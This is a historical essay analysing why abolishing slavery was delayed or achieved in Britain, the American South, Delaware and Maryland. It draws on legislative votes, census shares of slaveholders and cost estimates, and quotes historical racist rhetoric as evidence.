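Indifference among people who owned no slaves is a good explanation for the inaction before the 1780s. Kaufmann and Pape argue that by the middle of the eighteenth century most Britons thought slavery immoral, but hardly anyone proposed to do anything about it. Indifference is a poor explanation for the delay after 1792, by which time nearly a fifth of adult men had signed petitions. Some signatories even expected to lose money. In 1789, 769 Sheffield cutlers told Parliament that abolishing the slave trade would reduce their exports to Africa and that they wanted it abolished anyway.

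William Wilberforce, who led the campaign against the slave trade in the Commons, had only about thirty committed supporters there before 1806, roughly as many as the planters had. The other 600 or so members had no strong commitment either way. The public did care about the issue, but most people were not among those deciding it.

Party politics is the explanation that best fits the timing of abolition. The Commons passed a measure against the slave trade in 1792, but the Lords shelved it. Then Britain went to war with revolutionary France, and conservatives came to see every reform as a step towards revolution in Britain. By 1806–7, both parties wanted to look responsive to the public, and abolition was the easiest popular demand to grant. Catholic emancipation would have offended the king, and parliamentary reform would have taken away many members' seats, while the losses from ending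 the slave trade fell mostly overseas. Kaufmann and Pape call this a "saintly logroll", meaning that politicians supported the abolitionists for the credit and got no votes on other questions in return.

Something similar happened after 1829. The Tories, who had governed for most of the previous half-century, split over Catholic emancipation, and the Whigs took office late in 1830. The Whigs cared more about parliamentary reform than about slavery, but they needed Dissenting votes to win reform, and Dissenters wanted emancipation in return. Ministers also began to fear that they would lose the islands to civil war if they kept slavery, after a rising in Jamaica that began at Christmas 1831 and that Taylor says involved 60,000 slaves.

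Kaufmann and Pape conclude that the balance of power between the parties mattered most, and that without it Britain would almost certainly not have paid so much to end slavery. But when the economists Gwee and Tan studied votes on whether to withdraw the naval patrols that chased slave ships off West Africa, they found that ideology was the main factor behind support for keeping them, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). Both findings can be true, since conviction may explain which members voted for abolition, while party politics explains why their side won in 1807 and 1833 but not in 1796 or 1824. Neither would have mattered much without the other, because the parties were competing for the support of people who wanted slavery to end.

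### What the campaign cost Britain

Britons who owned no slaves also had something to lose from abolition. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost Britain an average of 1.78% of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867. About 5,000 Britons also died in the campaign, most of them sailors who caught diseases off West Africa.

| Source of loss | Share of national income per year |
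|---|---|
| Navy, diplomacy and courts | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slaveholders | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| The slave trade itself, including supplies to slavers | 0.55% |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Carrying sugar | 0.23% |
| Dearer sugar for British consumers | 0.24% |
| Total as published | 1.78% |

The rows add up to 1.95%. This differs from the published total by exactly the figure for exports to West Africa, so the published total may include those exports as part of the slave trade.

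The kind of loss each row describes matters more. The three losses that affected the government's own budget total 0.22%. Nearly all the rest is business that British merchants, shippers and manufacturers would have done if the trade had continued, and the size of that loss depends on what they earned from other business instead. Parliament also never voted on the whole sum. Members in 1807 expected other countries to follow Britain's example soon and did not know that the campaign would last sixty years. The estimate is therefore a better guide to what abolition turned out to cost than to what members had agreed to pay.

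Still, the losses were real, and many people knew about them. In 1833 Parliament voted to pay slaveholders £20 million. The cost was spread over taxpayers, whose taxes were expected to rise by 4% for ten years. In 1806 Liverpool, the centre of the slave trade, had replaced a well-known defender of the West India interest with an abolitionist member of Parliament. Abolition might have ruined a Liverpool slave merchant, but most of the town's voters had much less at risk.

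The price of sugar is the clearest evidence of how much ordinary Britons would pay to oppose slavery. After emancipation, Parliament kept a higher duty on foreign sugar, much of it grown by slaves in Cuba and Brazil. This cost British consumers between £5 million and £5.5 million a year from 1835 to 1846. The Commons refused to equalise the duties in 1841 but agreed to do so in 1846, so that slave-grown sugar could compete in Britain on the same terms as sugar from the freed colonies. The navy went on chasing slave ships, and in 1850 the Commons defeated a motion to withdraw it from West Africa. Voters were still willing to pay for the patrols, which cost a twentieth of one per cent of national income, but no longer for the sugar duties, which had cost them several times as much.

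## The American South, where a minority of families filled the legislatures

Slaveholders in the American South far outnumbered the West India interest, but they were a minority of free families in every state. By the 1850s nearly every white man in most southern states could vote. Non-owners could therefore have ended slavery in any of these states by voting together, yet none abolished it before the Civil War.

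### Families and legislators in 1860

Eleven slave states seceded from the Union in 1860 and 1861. In those states, the share of free families that owned slaves ranged from 20% in Arkansas to 46% in South Carolina and 49% in Mississippi, according to Weber State University's *Selected Statistics on Slavery in the United States*. Delaware had the lowest share of any slave state, at 3%, but even it refused Abraham Lincoln's offer to pay for abolition.

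Researchers have recently digitized the complete slave schedules, the census forms that list slaves under their holders' names. *IPUMS Full Count Datasets of Slaves and Slaveholders in the United States* (Hacker, Huynh and colleagues, 2024) puts the share of southern households that owned slaves at about three in ten. *The Persistence of Power* (Chyn, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives only 21% for white southern households, citing work from the 1970s. The higher figure fits the state percentages much better.

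The historian Ralph Wooster counted the slaveholders in each state legislature in 1860, and Macmillan reprints his results in an American history textbook. The table compares his results with the corresponding shares of families. Planters are people who owned at least twenty slaves.

| State | Families owning slaves | Legislators owning slaves | Legislators who were planters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mississippi | 49% | 73.4% | 49.5% |
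| South Carolina | 46% | 81.7% | 55.4% |
| Georgia | 37% | 71.6% | 29.0% |
| Alabama | 35% | 76.3% | 40.8% |
| Florida | 34% | 55.4% | 20.0% |
| Louisiana | 29% | 63.8% | 23.5% |
| Texas | 28% | 54.1% | 18.1% |
| North Carolina | 28% | 85.8% | 36.6% |
| Virginia | 26% | 67.3% | 24.2% |
| Tennessee | 25% | 66.0% | 14.0% |
| Kentucky | 23% | 60.6% | 8.4% |
| Arkansas | 20% | 42.0% | 13.0% |
| Missouri | 13% | 41.2% | 5.3% |
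| Maryland | 12% | 53.4% | 19.3% |

Slaveholders were a minority of families in all fourteen of these states but a majority of legislators in twelve. The gap was widest in North Carolina, where 28% of families and 86% of legislators held slaves.

If the legislature is counted as the group that decided, this is roughly what Smith would have expected, since masters made the laws and kept their slaves. But these masters had to win elections, and most of their voters owned no slaves. In Arkansas and Missouri, most legislators owned none either, and both states kept slavery. So having owners in the minority was not enough to end slavery, whether we count families or lawmakers.

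### Why voters elected slaveholders

Wealth explains part of the gap. Bellani, Hager and Maurer (2022) report in *The Long Shadow of Slavery* that Southern farmers with slaves were on average fourteen times as wealthy as those without. A man who worked his own fields could not easily leave them for a session of the legislature. Slaveholders also worked in the professions that supply politicians. Chiswick found many lawyers, doctors and clergymen among the slaveholders of 1850.

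Money can't fully explain slaveholding families' political advantage. Chyn and colleagues compared the sons of slaveholders with the sons of similarly wealthy non-owners after the Civil War. The slaveholders' sons were more likely to win office, even in years when emancipation had left their families much poorer. Bellani and colleagues found that about half of all Texas legislators in 1900 still came from slaveholding backgrounds. These men had no slaves left to protect, so family name and connections probably explain much of their advantage.

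Rich candidates also worked for their votes. Walter Steele, who ran for the North Carolina legislature in 1846, hated campaigning but said he had learned to speak with a "candied tongue". Macmillan also describes Mary Chesnut, the wife of a South Carolina senator, complaining about the attention her husband paid to poor men, including one with mud coming up between his toes.

Some state constitutions directly helped slaveholders. South Carolina's required members of the lower house to own either 500 acres and ten slaves or land of a certain value. North Carolina's favoured plantation districts by distributing Senate seats according to the taxes each district paid and by counting three-fifths of the slaves when distributing seats in the lower house.

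Slaveholders could win a legislative majority without malapportionment or property requirements for voting. Alabama apportioned seats by white population alone and let white men vote without owning property, yet 76% of its legislators owned slaves. Malapportionment may still have added to the slaveholders' majority in the Carolinas.

### Virginia's votes on abolition in January 1832

The effect of malapportionment is easier to measure in Virginia, because its House of Delegates held recorded votes on whether to legislate for abolition. Most of the state's slaves lived east of the Blue Ridge, in the coastal Tidewater and the Piedmont inland of it. Fewer lived in the Valley just west of the ridge, and fewer still beyond the Alleghenies.

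A Virginia convention had argued in 1829–30 about how to distribute legislative seats. Westerners wanted districts with equal numbers of white people. Eastern delegates replied that government existed to protect property as well as life, so the region with most of the taxable property should have most of the seats (Virginia Places, *1830 Constitution of Virginia*). The east won, and the new constitution fixed the House seats by region: 36 for the Tidewater, 42 for the Piedmont, 25 for the Valley and 31 for the counties beyond the Alleghenies (reprinted in West Virginia Archives and History, *An Amended Constitution*). The west therefore had 56 of 134 delegates (42%) and 13 of 32 senators (41%), however fast its population grew. One western protest compared the document to the constitution that Louis XVIII had handed down to France.

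In August 1831, Nat Turner and other slaves in Southampton County rebelled and killed about 55 white people. Petitions about slavery and free Black Virginians reached the legislature that winter, and the House referred them to a select committee. *Partus Sequitur Ventrem*, a chapter of a 1997 Virginia Tech thesis, shows that abolition had little chance there, since 19 of the 21 members owned slaves after the House enlarged the committee.

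On 11 January William Goode, a proslavery delegate, moved to discharge the committee from considering emancipation at all. Thomas Jefferson Randolph, a slaveholder and the former president's grandson, answered with a plan to put to the voters:

1. Children born to enslaved women on or after 4 July 1840 would become the property of the state, boys at 21 and girls at 18, if their owners still had them in Virginia.
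2. The state would hire them out until their earnings covered the cost of their removal from the United States.
3. Everyone born before that date would remain a slave for life.

This was a free-birth law with deportation at the end, and it would have cost owners very little. The owner in the earlier example held a man and a woman worth $300 each. If the woman had a son and a daughter just after the starting date, his loss, discounted at 10% from January 1832, would be about $42 out of $600, almost exactly what Pennsylvania's act cost the same owner. The plan encouraged him to avoid even that loss by selling the woman out of state before 1840.

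Yet proslavery delegates treated the plan as confiscation. Their objection makes more sense if we look at slave prices rather than the plan's text. Goode expected owners who saw emancipation coming to rush to sell their slaves, and feared that other states would then close their borders to slaves from Virginia. An owner's real stake depended on what buyers would still pay once they believed Virginia had turned against slavery, and it could have been much more than $42. Randolph also offered owners no compensation, a point that James Gholson and William Brodnax, the committee's chairman, pressed against him.

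On 16 January the committee reported that it was "inexpedient, for the present" to legislate for abolition. William Ballard Preston, a young western delegate, moved to substitute the opinion that some such law was expedient. The House voted on 25 January. The Nat Turner Project's *General Assembly Vote, January 25, 1832*, which prints the House journal, gives the counts on the first two motions.

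| Motion | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Postpone the whole question indefinitely (Witcher) | 60 | 71 |
| Declare some law for abolition expedient (Preston) | 58 | 73 |
| Add a preamble that calls slavery an evil and defers action (Bryce) | 67 | 60 |
| Adopt the committee's report with that preamble | 65 | 58 |

The preamble, which the Nat Turner Project also reprints, called for removing free Black people first and delaying action on slaves until there was "a more definite" development of public opinion.

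The names recorded in the first two votes show that thirteen delegates decided the matter. They voted against dropping the question and then against Preston, and no delegate did the reverse. One of them, Robert Powell, a slaveholder from Spotsylvania County, had told the House that he could hardly believe any member would deny that slavery was an evil. If eight of the thirteen had voted with Preston, he would have won by 66 to 65.

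About 46% of white Virginians lived in the west in 1830, so a fair share of seats would have given it 61 or 62 delegates instead of 56. Even if six seats had moved from east to west, and each had replaced a vote against Preston's motion with a vote for it, the motion would have failed by 64 to 67. That assumption is generous, since two of the three delegates from Frederick County in the Valley voted no. For the motion to pass, the west would have needed about 64 seats, or 48% of the House.

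A bill would then have had to pass the Senate. Even a proportional Senate would have had only about 15 westerners, two short of a majority. Preston's motion was only a statement of opinion and left the hard details for later. So malapportionment widened the defeat but probably did not cause it.

These sums include only white people. Enslaved Virginians were nearly two-fifths of the population, and together with western whites they made up about two-thirds of it. Excluding enslaved people changed the result far more than six misplaced seats could have.

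Within weeks of the debate, eastern members rejected a bill for loans to improve the state's transport. *Diary of Governor John Floyd, February 1832* attributes the vote partly to revenge. Western delegates badly wanted roads and canals and needed eastern votes to get them, so even members who owned no slaves had something to lose by opposing slavery.

The 1850 census counted more white Virginians west of the Blue Ridge than east of it, and a new constitution the next year finally gave the west a majority in the House, with 83 of 152 seats, though the east kept 30 of 50 in the Senate. West Virginia Archives and History describes this as giving the west practical control of the state government. But the west could not use that control to end slavery, because the same constitution forbade the legislature to emancipate any slave or any slave's descendants. The east accepted the new division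 of seats only with this ban in place. In 1860, two-thirds of Virginia's legislators still owned slaves.

### Helper and De Bow on the interests of non-owners

The most direct appeal to white southerners who owned no slaves came from Hinton Rowan Helper, a North Carolinian who published *The Impending Crisis of the South* in 1857. He argued that slavery made them poor. Helper cared little for the slaves themselves and wanted them out of the country.

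Much of the book consists of calculations from census figures. Land in the free states was worth $28.07 an acre on average and land in the slave states $5.34. Helper blamed slavery for the whole $22.73 difference, so by his reckoning a farmer with 100 acres would gain $2,273 from abolition. Under the rule for one vote, he was telling non-owners that they had no stake in slavery and much to gain from ending it, so they needed no conviction to vote for abolition. He urged them to form a party, vote slaveholders out of every office and tax slaves heavily enough to end slavery within a few years.

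The land calculation is weak because Northern farms were closer to large cities and railways and had more cleared ground. Abolition would not have closed the whole gap, and certainly not soon. But even a tenth of Helper's figure would have been a substantial sum for a small farmer.

James De Bow, a New Orleans editor who had supervised the 1850 census, replied in an 1860 pamphlet, *The Interest in Slavery of the Southern Non-Slaveholder*. He began by counting slaveholders' families among those with a direct interest in slavery. The census had found about 347,000 slaveholders, but De Bow estimated that they and their families came to about two million white people, or a third of the white population of the slave states.

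De Bow listed benefits for white Southerners who owned no slaves. He argued that even the poorest white man in the South was nobody's servant and ranked above every Black person. Such a man could also buy a slave once he had saved enough, which would spare his wife kitchen work and his children field work. De Bow also warned that if slavery ended, rich planters could sell their property and leave, while poor whites would have to stay and live as the equals of freed slaves.

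The hope of buying a slave had some basis. Hacker and colleagues matched slaveholders to the census of free people and found that hardly any white southern men under 20 held slaves in 1860, but 31.8% of those aged 50 to 74 did. Many men owned no slaves simply because they were young, so a poll of young men would have counted future owners, and the sons of current ones, among those with nothing to lose. Still, most non-owners had little chance of buying a slave. About two men in three reached old age without holding one, and a strong field hand sold for well over $1,000 by 1860.

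Others used slaves without owning them. Hiring was common enough that officials told the 1860 census enumerators to record both owner and employer where the two differed. A small farmer might also rely on a planter neighbour to gin his cotton, lend him money or buy his corn, and the neighbour was often a cousin. Under Virginia's 1830 constitution, voters declared their choices aloud, so a creditor could hear a debtor vote against his candidate.

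Slavery even kept some non-owners' taxes down. In Georgia, taxes on slaves brought in about half of the state's revenue in 1850, at a rate Macmillan calls trifling. Planters could have paid more, but abolition would still have left other taxpayers to replace the lost revenue.

None of this seems large enough to have outweighed a serious gain from abolition, if non-owners had expected one. Racial status and fear probably mattered more, and neither depended on owning slaves. More than half of the people in South Carolina and Mississippi were slaves. Many white people there believed emancipation would bring either a race war or Black political power, and regarded both as catastrophes. In Pennsylvania, German assemblymen whose voters owned almost no slaves had opposed abolition for what looks like a milder version of the same reason.

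It is hard to know how many non-owners would have agreed with Helper, because few had the chance to read him. Southern authorities banned his book and arrested people for distributing it. From the 1830s, influential white southerners had driven critics of slavery out of colleges and pulpits, and mobs attacked some of them. Non-owners' silence in the 1850s is therefore poor evidence that they were content. The suppression suggests that slaveholders worried about them.

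### Secession and enlistment

The secession crisis was a harder test for non-owners. The seven states of the lower South, where about 37% of white families owned slaves, left the Union before the fighting began at Fort Sumter in April 1861. Four more states, where about 25% did, left afterwards. The slave states that stayed had lower shares still, although Kentucky's (23%) was higher than that of Arkansas (20%), which seceded.

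Virginia divided along the same regional lines as in 1832. Its convention voted to secede on 17 April 1861 by 88 to 55, and very few delegates from east of the Blue Ridge were among the 55, according to the University of Richmond's *Secession Convention Proceedings*. Most of the 55 came from the northwest, the Valley and the counties near Maryland and Washington. MacKenzie notes in *The Slaveholders' War* that the 48 counties that became West Virginia in 1863 had fewer than 15,000 slaves in total, though he thinks historians have understated the importance of slavery there. Voting against secession did not mean opposing slavery, since many Unionists thought slavery was safer inside the Union than in a war.

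Slaveholding counties also had more than their share of seats in the secession conventions of 1861, according to a study by Mario Chacon and Jeffrey Jensen that Bellani and colleagues cite. Counting white voters equally might have made the results closer, but it probably would not have kept South Carolina or Mississippi in the Union.

Andrew Hall, Connor Huff and Shiro Kuriwaki found that owning slaves made men more likely to fight for the Confederacy, as we should expect if people respond to their stake in slavery. But most Confederate soldiers owned no slaves. Hacker and colleagues point out that many more had fathers or other relatives who did, and that many could expect to own slaves later if the Confederacy won. Some of the rest had little choice once conscription began in 1862. But non-owners who merely tolerated slavery would not have volunteered in such numbers in 1861. Defending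 their homes against an invading army must have been part of the reason they did.

### Proposals to create more slaveholders

Some defenders of slavery thought persuasion was not enough and wanted to give more white men a stake in the system. They had reason to worry, because the share of white southern men aged 40 to 44 who held slaves fell from 25.6% in 1850 to 20.2% in 1860. Hacker and colleagues warn that census officials changed the instructions between the two counts, so the true fall may have been different. But slave prices rose steeply during the decade, which made it harder to buy a first slave.

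The boldest proposal was to import slaves from Africa again. Congress had banned the trade from 1808 and made it punishable as piracy in 1820. Leonidas Spratt, a Charleston newspaper editor, campaigned from the early 1850s to reopen it, and Governor James Adams of South Carolina recommended doing so in 1856. They argued that cheap slaves would let poorer white men become owners, and that slavery would be safer if more voters had money invested in it. De Bow also supported the campaign. In 1859 a convention of southern businessmen and politicians at Vicksburg voted for repealing the laws against the trade.

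A more modest idea was to protect a family's first slave from creditors. Many states already protected a home or a farmer's tools from seizure for debt. With the same protection for one slave, a small owner would still own a slave after a bad harvest and would keep voting as a slaveholder.

The import plan was an attempt to turn non-owning voters into slaveholders, but it conflicted with the interests of existing owners. The average slaveholder of 1860 had ten slaves. If they were worth $800 each and imports cut prices by a quarter, he would lose $2,000. In return, slavery would be slightly less likely to end some day, a benefit every slaveholder would share whether or not he had supported imports. Virginia's owners had even more reason to object, because many made money by selling slaves to the cotton states.

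Smith argued that slaveholders who make the laws would not give up their property by freeing their slaves. In the South, they would not accept a partial loss even to keep slavery safe. White men who wanted to buy a first slave were the only group that clearly stood to gain, and they held few seats.

The southern states also could not have lawfully reopened the trade by themselves. Only Congress could repeal the ban, and in December 1856 the House resolved, by 183 votes to 8, that doing so would be unwise. Most southern members voted with the majority. Some thought the trade inhumane, and others feared that the demand to reopen it would divide the South and help the Republicans.

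The proposal to protect a farmer's first slave from seizure for debt had a different flaw. Slaves were some of the best security a farmer could offer a lender, and lenders would not have accepted security they could not seize. The exemption would have helped men who already owned a slave but made it harder for others to borrow the money to buy one. Merchants and planters who lent money also had an obvious reason to oppose it, and it never became general law in the South.

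The other way to keep ownership widespread was to stop owners from selling slaves to the places that paid most for them. Brazil's coffee provinces tried this later by taxing slaves brought in from other provinces. In the United States the trade from the upper South to the cotton states continued, and politicians in the lower South worried that Virginia and Maryland would sell off their slaves and then have no reason to defend slavery.

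The seceding states banned the African slave trade in their 1861 constitution, though they could have reopened it without asking the U.S. Congress. They also gave the Confederate Congress power to stop slave imports from states outside the Confederacy, a warning to Virginia's slaveholders that they might lose their best customers if Virginia stayed in the Union.

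## Delaware, Maryland and the US Congress from 1861 to 1865

No southern state abolished slavery before the war, and almost everyone in American politics agreed that Congress had no power over slavery inside a state. Ending it nationwide would take a constitutional amendment, which slaveholders had far more power to block than their numbers would suggest.

### The slaveholders' national veto

By De Bow's generous estimate, two million people belonged to slaveholding families, or about a tenth of the country's white population in 1850. Three rules in the Constitution magnified their influence:

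1. The three-fifths clause counted three-fifths of a state's slaves when Congress distributed House seats, and therefore votes for president. By the 1860 census figures that the University of Maryland reprints, this added 2.4 million to the 8.4 million free people in the slave states, an increase of 28%.
2. Every state had two senators. Fifteen of the 33 states allowed slavery in 1860, so they held 30 of the 66 seats.
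3. An amendment needed two-thirds of each house of Congress and then three-quarters of the states. Any nine states could block one in 1860.

If the fifteen slave states had voted together, they could have blocked an amendment in a union of up to 59 states. The veto belonged to the states, and slaveholders could use it only because they ran those states.

Personal interest had probably helped to shape these rules. At the Constitutional Convention of 1787, delegates tended to follow their states' interests when voting on how to apportion seats, and statistical analysis of those votes shows that a delegate's personal interest and religious background strengthened this tendency. State interests affected votes on regulating the slave trade only in certain regions, so slave ownership doesn't explain everything the delegates did.

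Many members of Congress also owned slaves. Weil, Blanco and Dominguez (2022), in *More than 1,800 congressmen once enslaved Black people*, searched census records and other documents for the *Washington Post* to find out which members had done so. Slaveholders made up about half of Congress in 1820, when it passed the Missouri Compromise, which admitted Missouri as a slave state but banned slavery from most of the remaining western territory to its north. Among slaveholding members, 44% voted against the compromise, compared with 25% of the others.

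So slaveholders in Congress were more likely to resist a limit on slavery, but most did not vote against the one in the Missouri Compromise, which freed none of their slaves and admitted Missouri as a slave state. By 1859–61, nearly 100 Democrats in Congress owned slaves, but only one Republican did.

### The free-soil interest

Most northern voters had no stake in slavery, but many cared a lot about where it spread. Congress governed the western territories directly, so an ordinary majority could ban slavery there. Northern farmers who hoped to move west did not want to bid against planters for land, and labourers did not want to compete with slaves for work. Each new slave state would also add two senators to defend slavery. Under the rule for one vote, a northerner stood to gain from a ban in the territories and could vote for it without any moral conviction.

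This interest did little for people who were already slaves. In 1846 David Wilmot, a Pennsylvania congressman, proposed to ban slavery from any land the United States took from Mexico, and he said openly that he was defending free white labour. The House passed his ban, but the Senate refused it. Some opponents of slavery's expansion did not want free Black neighbours either. Weil and colleagues note that John Logan, a future Illinois senator who owned no slaves, had tried to ban Black people from Illinois when he was a state lawmaker.

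Even a state that kept slavery could hold this position. In February 1847 Delaware's legislature asked its members of Congress to oppose any new territory that would not be free, according to the Nabb Research Center's *Record #67 from Delaware Enrolled Bills 1776-1911*.

The Republicans won the presidency in 1860 on a promise to stop slavery from expanding but leave it alone where it existed. By early March 1861, most members from the lower South had left Congress and slaveholders were a small minority there, but Congress still approved an amendment that would have permanently protected slavery in the states. Its supporters hoped to stop secession, but too few states ratified it for it to take effect.

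### Why Delaware refused to be paid

Delaware had 1,798 slaves in 1860, under 2% of its population, and 19,829 free Black residents. Weber State University's *Statistics on Slavery* lists 587 slaveholders, of whom 237 held a single slave. George Fisher, the state's only congressman, put the number of voters at 16,000. Even if every slaveholder could vote, they would have made up less than 4% of the electorate.

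Slavery had been shrinking in Delaware since the Revolution. *The Proving Ground* (Muchnick 2019) explains that farmers had switched from tobacco, which needed almost daily attention, to wheat and corn, for which they could hire help in the busy weeks. A law of 1787 also restricted the sale of slaves out of state, so owners who obeyed it could not get the prices that cotton planters paid. Many owners in Sussex County, in the south, broke the law. Both changes reduced what an owner stood to lose from abolition.

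Abolition had nevertheless failed several times. The speaker of the Delaware House defeated a gradual abolition plan in 1803 with a casting vote, according to the Women History Blog's *Colonial Delaware*. In 1847 the House passed an abolition bill, but the state Senate blocked it. According to the University of Delaware, abolitionists had thought they could win because slaveholders did not dominate the legislature.

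Lincoln thought so too. In November 1861 he offered Fisher, himself a slaveholder, federal money to buy the freedom of Delaware's slaves. *Abraham Lincoln and Delaware*, from Abraham Lincoln's Classroom, reports that Lincoln suggested $300 a slave and Fisher asked for $500. Civil War Notebook (2011) transcribes a newspaper's account of the bill that Fisher's side prepared:

1. Slaves would become free at 35, and slavery would end completely by 1872.
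2. Children born to enslaved mothers after the act would serve until 21 if male and 18 if female.
3. Congress would give the state $900,000 in interest-bearing bonds, in ten yearly instalments, to compensate owners.

The payment would have been about $500 a slave, or $1,500 for the average slaveholder, and owners would have kept their slaves for some years longer. Taxpayers across the Union would have shared the cost. If each state had paid in proportion to its population, Delaware's share would have been about $3,200, or only 20 cents a voter.

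Fisher found enough support in the state Senate, but his side expected to lose by one vote in the House and gave up early in 1862. Some accounts say the legislature narrowly defeated the bill, but Mr. Lincoln and Freedom's *Compensated Emancipation* quotes the historian John Hope Franklin as saying that it met too much opposition for anyone to introduce it.

Because the gap was one vote, the distribution of seats could have decided the outcome. Each of Delaware's three counties had three senators and seven representatives under the constitution of 1792, according to the Delaware Public Archives. New Castle County, in the north, had nearly half the state's people and very few slaves. Seats in proportion to population would have given it ten of the 21 House seats instead of seven. If most of the extra members had supported Fisher, his bill would probably have passed the House.

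But malapportionment explains only the last vote or two. It could not have stopped the bill unless many people without slaves had also opposed it, and they gave several reasons. Most Democrats disliked it because it came from a Republican president, and some said that Delaware should end slavery in its own way, if at all. Others doubted that Congress would keep its promise to pay. If the state had had to cover the whole cost, it would have come to about $56 a voter, perhaps two months' wages for a labourer.

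Many Delawareans who had freed slaves without compensation also thought it unfair to pay owners who had kept theirs. A few antislavery Republicans refused to compensate owners at all. As in New York in 1785, people who agreed that slavery should end could not agree on the terms.

Race was probably the most important reason. Freeing every slave would have raised the number of free Black people in Delaware by only 9%, so employers and workers would hardly have noticed. White opponents mainly feared that Black people would then claim equal rights. The legislature had spent decades preventing this by requiring free Black people to carry passes, barring them from voting and from testifying against whites, and limiting how long they could leave the state.

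Fisher knew he faced opposition and tried to overcome it by promising white voters a benefit. According to a Dickinson College note on Patience Essah's history of Delaware slavery, he said enough federal money would be left over to help remove the state's entire Black population, including those already free. This evidently did not reassure enough people. When he ran for re-election in November 1862, he later recalled, his opponents called him a "blackhearted abolitionist" who wanted to force Black and white people to marry. He lost by 37 votes while many Delaware soldiers, who might have supported him, were away at the front.

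That result suggests the state was almost evenly divided, but the legislature did not moderate its position as slavery collapsed elsewhere. In February 1865 the governor recommended ratifying the Thirteenth Amendment, which would abolish slavery throughout the country, and both houses refused. In 1866 the legislature passed a resolution, which Dickinson College reprints, protesting against Black suffrage in Washington. It declared that God had marked white people as superior and that any attempt at social or political equality was futile.

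Delaware is therefore the clearest case against the idea that slavery ends once owners are a small enough minority. Hardly anyone there owned slaves, and Lincoln had offered to compensate those who did. Like Pennsylvania's Germans in 1780, the non-owners feared losing status, and this fear outweighed whatever they felt about slavery. Party loyalty must have mattered too, though its effect is hard to separate from that of race because Democrats campaigned on race.

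The District of Columbia had 3,185 slaves in 1860, more than Delaware, but it was governed by Congress, in which its residents had no vote. Congress abolished slavery in the District in April 1862 and paid owners an average of up to $300 a slave, well below the amount per slave that Delaware had turned down.

Lincoln also tried to interest the other loyal slave states in compensated abolition. In his *Letter to James A McDougal*, reprinted by Teaching American History, he calculated that paying $400 for every slave in Delaware, Maryland, Kentucky, Missouri and the District would cost $173 million, less than the cost of 87 days of the war. Congress resolved in April 1862 to help any state that adopted gradual abolition, but 85% of Democrats and border-state members opposed the resolution, according to Civil War Months' *The Day-Star of a New National Dawn* (2022). No state took up the offer.

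### Maryland's oath and its soldiers' ballots

In 1860 Maryland had 87,189 slaves, 48 times as many as Delaware, and most of its legislators were slaveholders. It abolished slavery in 1864, without compensating owners, after changing who could vote. Its non-owners were not obviously more generous than Delaware's.

Maryland's slaves lived mostly in the south of the state and on the Eastern Shore. Based on figures in the Maryland State Archives' *Black Marylanders 1860*, they were 44% of the people in Calvert County but only 1% in Baltimore, which had a third of the state's free population. Civil War News' *The Dismantling of Slavery in Maryland* describes a similar regional split among the state's Unionists, between Unconditional Unionists, who wanted immediate abolition, and Conditional Unionists, who were strongest in the slaveholding areas.

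The Unconditionals won the legislature in November 1863, with some help from the army. At Princess Anne, on the Eastern Shore, soldiers arrested the election judges after one man had voted, according to William Starr Myers's history, *The Maryland Constitution of 1864*. In April 1864, voters chose by 31,593 to 19,524 to hold a convention to write a new constitution. The count in Baltimore was 9,102 to 87, which suggests that the vote there was not free, because the city was divided.

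The convention's constitution abolished slavery. It also took the vote from men who had supported the Confederacy and required other voters to swear that they had not. The delegates applied the same oath to the vote to ratify the constitution. Under the text in the Maryland State Archives' *Supplement to the Maryland Code*, officials had to certify that every voter had sworn the oath. The governor was to throw out the returns of any county without this certification, unless he was satisfied that its voters had taken the oath. Soldiers serving outside Maryland could vote from their camps.

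Marylanders voted on 12 and 13 October 1864. *The Maryland Constitution of 1864* gives the accepted soldiers' ballots and the final totals, from which the home vote follows:

| | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Votes cast in Maryland | 27,541 | 29,536 |
| Soldiers' votes from outside the state | 2,633 | 263 |
| Total | 30,174 | 29,799 |

The constitution lost by 1,995 votes among those who voted at home, even with the oath in place. Soldiers supported it by ten to one, and their votes carried it by 375 overall. Myers argues that the soldiers' lopsided vote need not mean fraud, since men who fought together for the Union were likely to agree about politics.

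Samuel Miles, a slaveholder whom election judges had turned away for refusing the oath, asked a court to throw out the soldiers' votes. He complained that the state was about to take his slaves without compensation, and that the soldiers had not sworn the oath demanded of him. The court dismissed his petition.

It is impossible to say how many men like Miles the oath excluded. About 92,000 Marylanders had voted for president in 1860, and fewer than 60,000 voted on the constitution. Some of those who did not vote had joined the Confederate army, and others may have stayed at home out of indifference or fear. But only 376 more votes against the constitution would have defeated it, so a vote under the old rules would very likely have kept slavery in Maryland for another year, even though only about one in eight families held slaves.

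The war had also reduced what owners could lose from abolition. Thousands of slaves had escaped or joined the Union army, and those who remained were worth much less than in 1860 because they might leave too. Even so, nearly half of voters chose to keep the old constitution.

In 1867 Maryland adopted another constitution, which let the excluded men vote again, according to Maryland400's *An 1867 constitution reverses the one in 1864, re-infranchising returning Confederates* (2024). They could not bring back slavery, because the Thirteenth Amendment forbade it, but a committee of the Maryland House of Delegates reminded Congress of the financial aid it had promised in 1862.

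### The Thirteenth Amendment

The seceding states lost their veto over abolition when they gave up their seats in Congress. They were entitled to 22 senators and 58 representatives, but nearly all of those seats were empty when Congress voted on the Thirteenth Amendment.

The Senate passed the Thirteenth Amendment in April 1864 by 38 to 6. Weil and colleagues identified nine sitting senators who had owned slaves. Three of them voted for the amendment, compared with 35 of the 40 who had never owned any. Both of Delaware's senators, Willard Saulsbury and George Riddle, held slaves in 1860 and voted no. Only about 3% of Delaware's families held slaves, but the legislature had chosen slaveholders for both of the state's Senate seats.

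We can't learn much about the effect of owning slaves from only nine senators. Former owners were also more likely to be Democrats and to represent slave states, either of which could explain a vote against the amendment. Their votes did not affect the result, because the 35 senators who had never owned slaves were enough to pass it alone.

The amendment was harder to pass in the House, where the first vote, in June 1864, fell short of the required two-thirds. John Osborne of Dickinson College gives the count as 95 to 65, though other accounts give 93 votes in favor. Lincoln won re-election in November and then lobbied border-state members himself. On 31 January 1865 the same House passed the amendment by 119 to 56, with two votes to spare.

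Delaware's only representative, Nathaniel Smithers, voted for the Thirteenth Amendment. He had won his seat in 1863 after Democrats boycotted the election to protest the soldiers sent to watch the polls. He had already lost the next election (Quill Project, *United States Thirteenth Amendment 1863-65*), so Delaware's voters could no longer punish him for his vote.

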